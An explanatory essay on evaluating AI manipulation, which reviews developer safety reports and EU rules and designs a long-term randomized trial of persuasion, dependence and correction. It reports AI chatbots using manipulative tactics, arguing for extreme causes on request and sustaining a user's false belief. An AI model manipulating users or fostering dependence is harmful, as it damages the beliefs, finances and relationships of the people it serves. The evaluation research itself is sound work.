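Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of 610 people in Britain, in which 421 talked to an AI and 189 read flip cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor but did not clearly change more minds. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same maximum odds ratio for belief change, 3.6.

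An odds ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline. If 20% of people who read the cards switched sides, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47% of the AI group did. If only 2% of the card readers switched, it would mean about 7%. The ratio also doesn't measure how far people moved or how long the change lasted.

The company sets an alert threshold below the danger threshold to leave a safety margin until the next round of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, but the card doesn't give the threshold's value.

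The April 2026 framework also introduced lower levels for significant but not severe harm. These levels cover AI research, models that undermine human control, and weapons such as biological ones, but not manipulation. A lower level for manipulation could cover dependence, which can ruin individual lives without causing harm on a scale that counts as severe under the framework.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for highly manipulative models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That may be reasonable for political campaigns, which opponents can see and answer, but it is less reassuring for romance fraud, in which offenders turn victims against the relatives who might defend them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, devotes about 15 pages to the risk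 of manipulation and includes testing by outside groups.

### Other developers and European rules

OpenAI's 2024 test of spoken conversations with GPT-4o included a follow-up after a week. But in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures could stop a fraudster who uses ChatGPT, but they are less suited to a case like Allan Brooks's, in which nobody was misusing the chatbot.

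Other developers have kept the category. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

Some outside tests measure only what a model will attempt. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful causes such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never did so on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A model that refuses to argue for something won't persuade anyone of it, but the test doesn't measure how the arguments affect the people who hear them.

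The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and its voluntary Code of Practice both define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Code, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers who sign should assess, and mentions multi-turn conversations as a particular concern. Its definition covers influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, so it might not cover one lonely user's dependence.

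Under a rule about results, how long a belief lasts matters more. A false belief that disappears by the next morning may do no significant harm, but if it lasts for a year, it could cost someone their savings. A developer that measures only the first hour can't tell these cases apart.

### A test that continues after the conversation

A fuller test would have seven parts. In this table, "published" means a study has already used or suggested the part with AI, and "inference" means the part follows from the fraud evidence.

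| Part | What to measure | Fraud finding behind it | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | Effect of eight chats compared with one | Romance offenders often message for weeks before asking for money | Published: *Talk2AI* held four weekly chats. Inference: the comparison with one chat |
| Follow-ups | Retention after a week, a month, three months and a year | First and second mail fraud payments were 201 days apart on average | Published: Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people once. Inference: the spacing |
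| Correction test | Share of the effect that survives good contrary evidence | Some victims dismissed relatives and police | Published: Costello and colleagues corrected people within minutes. Inference: waiting for weeks |
| Removal test | Beliefs, unaided judgement and wellbeing without the AI | Victims grew anxious when an offender disappeared | Published: Zhao and colleagues blocked AI for two weeks. Inference: doing so after persuasion |
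| Real behaviour | How many requests for money a person grants | Chronic victims paid often, in small sums | Published: Shen and colleagues suggested measuring willingness to pay. Inference: repeating the request |
| Contact with other people | Whom people tell, and whose advice they follow | Most warned victims who were asked had told nobody about the scam | Published: Fang and colleagues measured socialising. Inference: asking about advice |
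| Most affected people | Share of all payments made by the top 10%, and whether the same people stay at the top | 9% of mail fraud victims supplied 62% of the money | Inference |

Combining the parts in one trial is also an inference. The trial could randomly assign participants to four groups and use a claim about something invented, such as the benefits of a fictional savings app.

| Group | Weeks 1 to 7 | Week 8 |
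|---|---|---|
| Repeated persuasion | A weekly chat in which the AI argues for the claim | Another such chat |
| Familiar persuader | A weekly neutral chat with the same AI | The AI argues for the claim for the first time |
| Single session | No chats | The AI argues for the claim for the first time |
| Control | A weekly neutral chat | Another neutral chat |

**Repeated contact.** Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of repeating the argument. Comparing the second and third would show whether people are easier to persuade once they know the persuader, which romance-baiting relies on. All three persuaded groups get their last argument in week 8, so more recent contact can't explain a difference between them, as it could in the trials of fraud reminders. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants had mostly forgotten the persuasion after ten months, think the real-world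 consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

The year-long follow-up allows time for slow patterns like the 201-day gap in the mail frauds. The earlier follow-ups would show whether the effect falls quickly and then levels off, which existing trials have not settled. Follow-ups also help to show that the first result was real because, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, effects that last for months are hard to explain as careless answers or attempts to please the researchers.

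Asking about the claim four times could keep it in people's minds. Researchers could check this by skipping the early follow-ups for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else at the end of the year.

**Correction test.** After the one-month follow-up, a random half of each group would receive good evidence against the claim. The control group needs it too, because evidence can change the mind of someone who was never persuaded:

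Share that survives = gap between groups after the correction ÷ gap before it

Suppose the persuaded group averages 60 and the control group 50. After both groups read the evidence, their averages fall to 46 and 40. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 6, so 60% of the persuasive effect remains, even though the persuaded group's 14-point drop looks like a successful correction.

Researchers should also vary the source of the correction. Some people could hear it from another AI, some by letter and some from a friend they had named at the start. If the friend is the least effective source for people who have chatted for eight weeks, the friend's position would resemble that of a fraud victim's daughter. Researchers should then offer everyone an easy way to check the claim, record who declines, and ask whether people remember the correction and believe it. People's responses to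 the next request for money would show whether they act on it.

In a removal test, a random half of each group that had weekly chats would lose access to the AI for two weeks. Researchers could compare their wellbeing and their accuracy on unaided tasks with those of the people who kept access, to see whether they are worse off without it. To see whether people find it hard to cut down, researchers could ask beforehand how much money each person would want to give up the AI for a week. They should record a refusal of any reasonable sum as a result, rather than treat the person as a dropout. After access returns, the software's logs would show how soon each person starts using the AI again.

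To measure real behaviour, researchers would send everyone the same ten requests for a small part of a bonus, spread over the year, and count both the requests people grant and those they ignore. Some requests should come from the AI on a new subject, and others from a stranger on the old subject. Someone who grants only the AI's requests probably trusts the source, while someone who also pays the stranger probably believes the claim.

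Before the first chat, participants would list the people they regularly talk to, so that researchers could use later surveys to detect a fall in contact. In those surveys, participants would also report who knows about the AI's advice and whose advice they follow.

### How many people the test needs

The number depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

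The 1.96 is for the usual 5% two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. We assume that ratings still have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's first answers.

| Effect | People per group who must answer | Recruits per group if 69% return | Recruits per group if 40% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points | 38 | 55 | 95 |
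| 5 points | 252 | 365 | 630 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 2,275 | 3,925 |

The first row shows the AI's immediate effect in the ten-month study, and the last shows roughly what remained. Detecting the remaining effect takes about 40 times as many answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Allowing for dropout makes the difference larger. In the ten-month study, 69% of participants returned, but they had not been asked to chat every week. In *Talk2AI*, only 31% of those who registered completed all four weekly chats.

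If 40% of participants return, a study with four groups would need to recruit 3,925 people per group, or about 15,700 in total. Google DeepMind's nine experiments had 10,101 participants, so a large developer could probably recruit enough people, though each would have to stay in the study for more than a year.

Testing whether repeated persuasion makes a correction less effective requires an even larger sample, because researchers have to compare two differences. This takes four times as many people as estimating one difference with the same precision. With 1,570 people answering in each group, the trial could detect a difference of about 4 points in the correction's effect, but would often miss one of 2 points.

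### Finding the people who are badly affected

None of these numbers guarantees that the trial would include anyone like a chronic fraud victim. If an AI severely affects 1 person in 500, the chance that a trial of 1,000 people includes none of them is:

(1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 13%

Among 421 people, the number who talked to an AI in the Gemini 3 Pro safety test, the chance is 43%.

Researchers who include such a person in a study also have to recognise them. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 and follow a bell curve, about 6 people in 1,000 will appear to have moved 50 points or more by chance. Only 2 in 1,000 would be real cases, so most of the shifts that large would be noise.

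Counting only people who cross the 50-point line at two follow-ups greatly reduces errors from noise. If the noise in the two follow-ups is independent, the chance that it carries someone across both times is 0.6% × 0.6%, or about 1 in 26,000 using the unrounded figures. In practice the noise won't be fully independent, since a person who misreads the question once may misread it again.

Even confirmed cases don't show that the AI was responsible, because some people in the control group will develop severe problems too. Suppose the rate is 1 in 1,000 without persuasion and 1 in 500 with it:

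People per group ≈ 7.85 × [0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999] ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

A study can be smaller if it recruits people at higher risk. If the rates are ten times as high, at 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, the same calculation gives about 2,300 people. Candidates include people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and those whose beliefs changed most in an earlier experiment. These are the people a developer most needs to know about, though the results would apply only to people like them.

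### Dropout and discontinued models

Recruiting more people makes up for the precision a study loses when participants drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias. The people who drop out may have kept less of the effect than those who return, which would make the measured effect too large. Or they may be too absorbed in the AI to answer surveys, which would make it too small.

The best protection against people dropping out of surveys is an outcome that can be measured without one. The postal inspectors in the warning letter trial knew who had paid again without asking anyone. An AI trial could use logs of whether people reopened the app or granted a request. Larger payments for later surveys would also help, as would a one-question version for people who have stopped answering the long one.

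A year-long trial may also end after the model it tested is out of date. If Google DeepMind had begun one when it reported on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it would have published its report on Gemini 4 Argon before the last follow-up. A developer could use the older results to make a prediction for the new model:

Predicted lasting effect = new model's immediate effect × retention measured with an older model

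If the immediate effect is 15 points and retention is 14%, as in the ten-month study, the predicted effect after ten months is about 2 points. This prediction holds only if retention is similar across models. The retention rate should also come from a study of the same kind of claim, because retention differed so much between conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions.

There is a little evidence that immediate effects carry over from one model to another. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o and found shifts of almost the same size. But they counted shifts in either direction, so ordinary noise could make two models look alike. Nobody knows whether retention or dependence carries over too. Researchers could find out by keeping one old model running and including it in each new trial.

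### The ethics of long trials

A long trial of harmful persuasion with 23,500 people per group would be large enough to confirm that persuasion doubles a severe harm, but it would be expected to harm about 24 people who would otherwise have been fine. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they used only invented products and small sums.

Invented products also suit a longer trial. A false belief about a fictional savings app can do little damage, and participants won't hear other people argue for or against the app. But participants may care too little about it to defend their belief. Researchers can also test opinions on which reasonable people disagree, with the AI arguing for one side with half the participants and for the other side with the rest.

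Researchers could also tell participants in advance that an AI may argue for false claims, without saying which, and ask them to consent to this. This respects people's choices better than revealing the deception only at the end, but it would make them more suspicious, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect on people who had no warning.

Debriefing is harder to solve. Once participants are debriefed, the trial can no longer measure uncorrected belief, so debriefing has to come late, when some people may have held the belief for a year. Researchers also can't assume that debriefing will work, because resistance to correction is one of the things they are trying to measure. It would be sensible to start with a small pilot on a trivial claim, debrief everyone after a month, measure them again later, and run the longer trial only if the belief had almost disappeared. King (2026),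 in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to run ethical tests on more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

The warning letter trial suggests a better way to study severe harm, because it randomly assigned help to people who were already paying scammers and exposed nobody to fraud. An AI company could find users who have long conversations about a grand discovery and randomly offer some of them a second opinion from a chat with no history, similar to the one that helped Brooks. If those users act on the belief less often than the users who weren't offered one, that is evidence that the original chat was helping to sustain it. The company would still need tens of thousands of people to detect a rare harm, but it already has them as users, and an independent board could stop the trial early if the help clearly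 worked.

This approach can also include vulnerable people, because offering them help raises fewer objections than trying to mislead them. Ethics boards often keep them out of persuasion experiments for good reason, but leaving them out can make an AI look safer than it is. About half of the people who reported their own experiences to the Human Line Project mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so a trial that excluded everyone with one might miss many of the cases that matter.

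### Privacy of chat records

The conversation itself is the best record of how a belief develops, but it can also contain someone's illnesses, debts and marriage problems, and details about friends and relatives who never agreed to be in a study. Removing names gives limited protection. The public *Talk2AI* files link each person's chats to a date of birth, household size, education and type of job, and someone who knew the person might recognise them from that combination.

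Companies can reduce the risk by having software label the conversations and showing researchers only the counts or summaries, as Anthropic did in its study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. But automatic labels can be wrong, and outsiders can't check them against the text.

To follow a belief over time, researchers have to link one person's conversations, which is hard to justify without that person's consent. Volunteers could agree to have their conversations linked for a year, with the right to delete any conversation before researchers read it. People with something to hide from their families may not join, or may delete the most relevant parts, so the panel would miss some of the worst cases. Counts from all users would give a rough idea of how many it missed.

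### Single-session tests as a first screen

Given these obstacles, the short test is still worth keeping. It can detect a 12.9-point effect with 38 people per group, while detecting a 2-point effect a year later might take 3,925 recruits. Unlike a year-long trial, it is quick enough for a developer to run on several versions of a model before release, when there is still time to change the one that goes out.

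A short test is also informative when it finds almost no effect. If an AI can't change people's opinions during a conversation, there is usually no lasting change to measure. The test still needs real people, because automated ratings of transcripts are a poor substitute.

The screen works much worse for attachment. Warm chatbots clearly increased people's wish for AI companionship over a month, but had no detectable effect on it after a single session. A model could therefore pass a persuasion test and still make people dependent. Models meant for companionship should get a longer trial whatever their first result.

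For other models, developers could follow up those with the largest immediate effects and a random sample of those that passed the screen. Without the random sample, nobody would learn what the screen misses. Starting could cost little, because Google DeepMind has published the materials for its experiments and another team could reuse them, adding only consent to a later survey. But the sampling would have to continue for some time. If ten randomly chosen models that passed the screen showed no lasting problem, up to 26% of all passing models could still have a hidden one, at 95% confidence.
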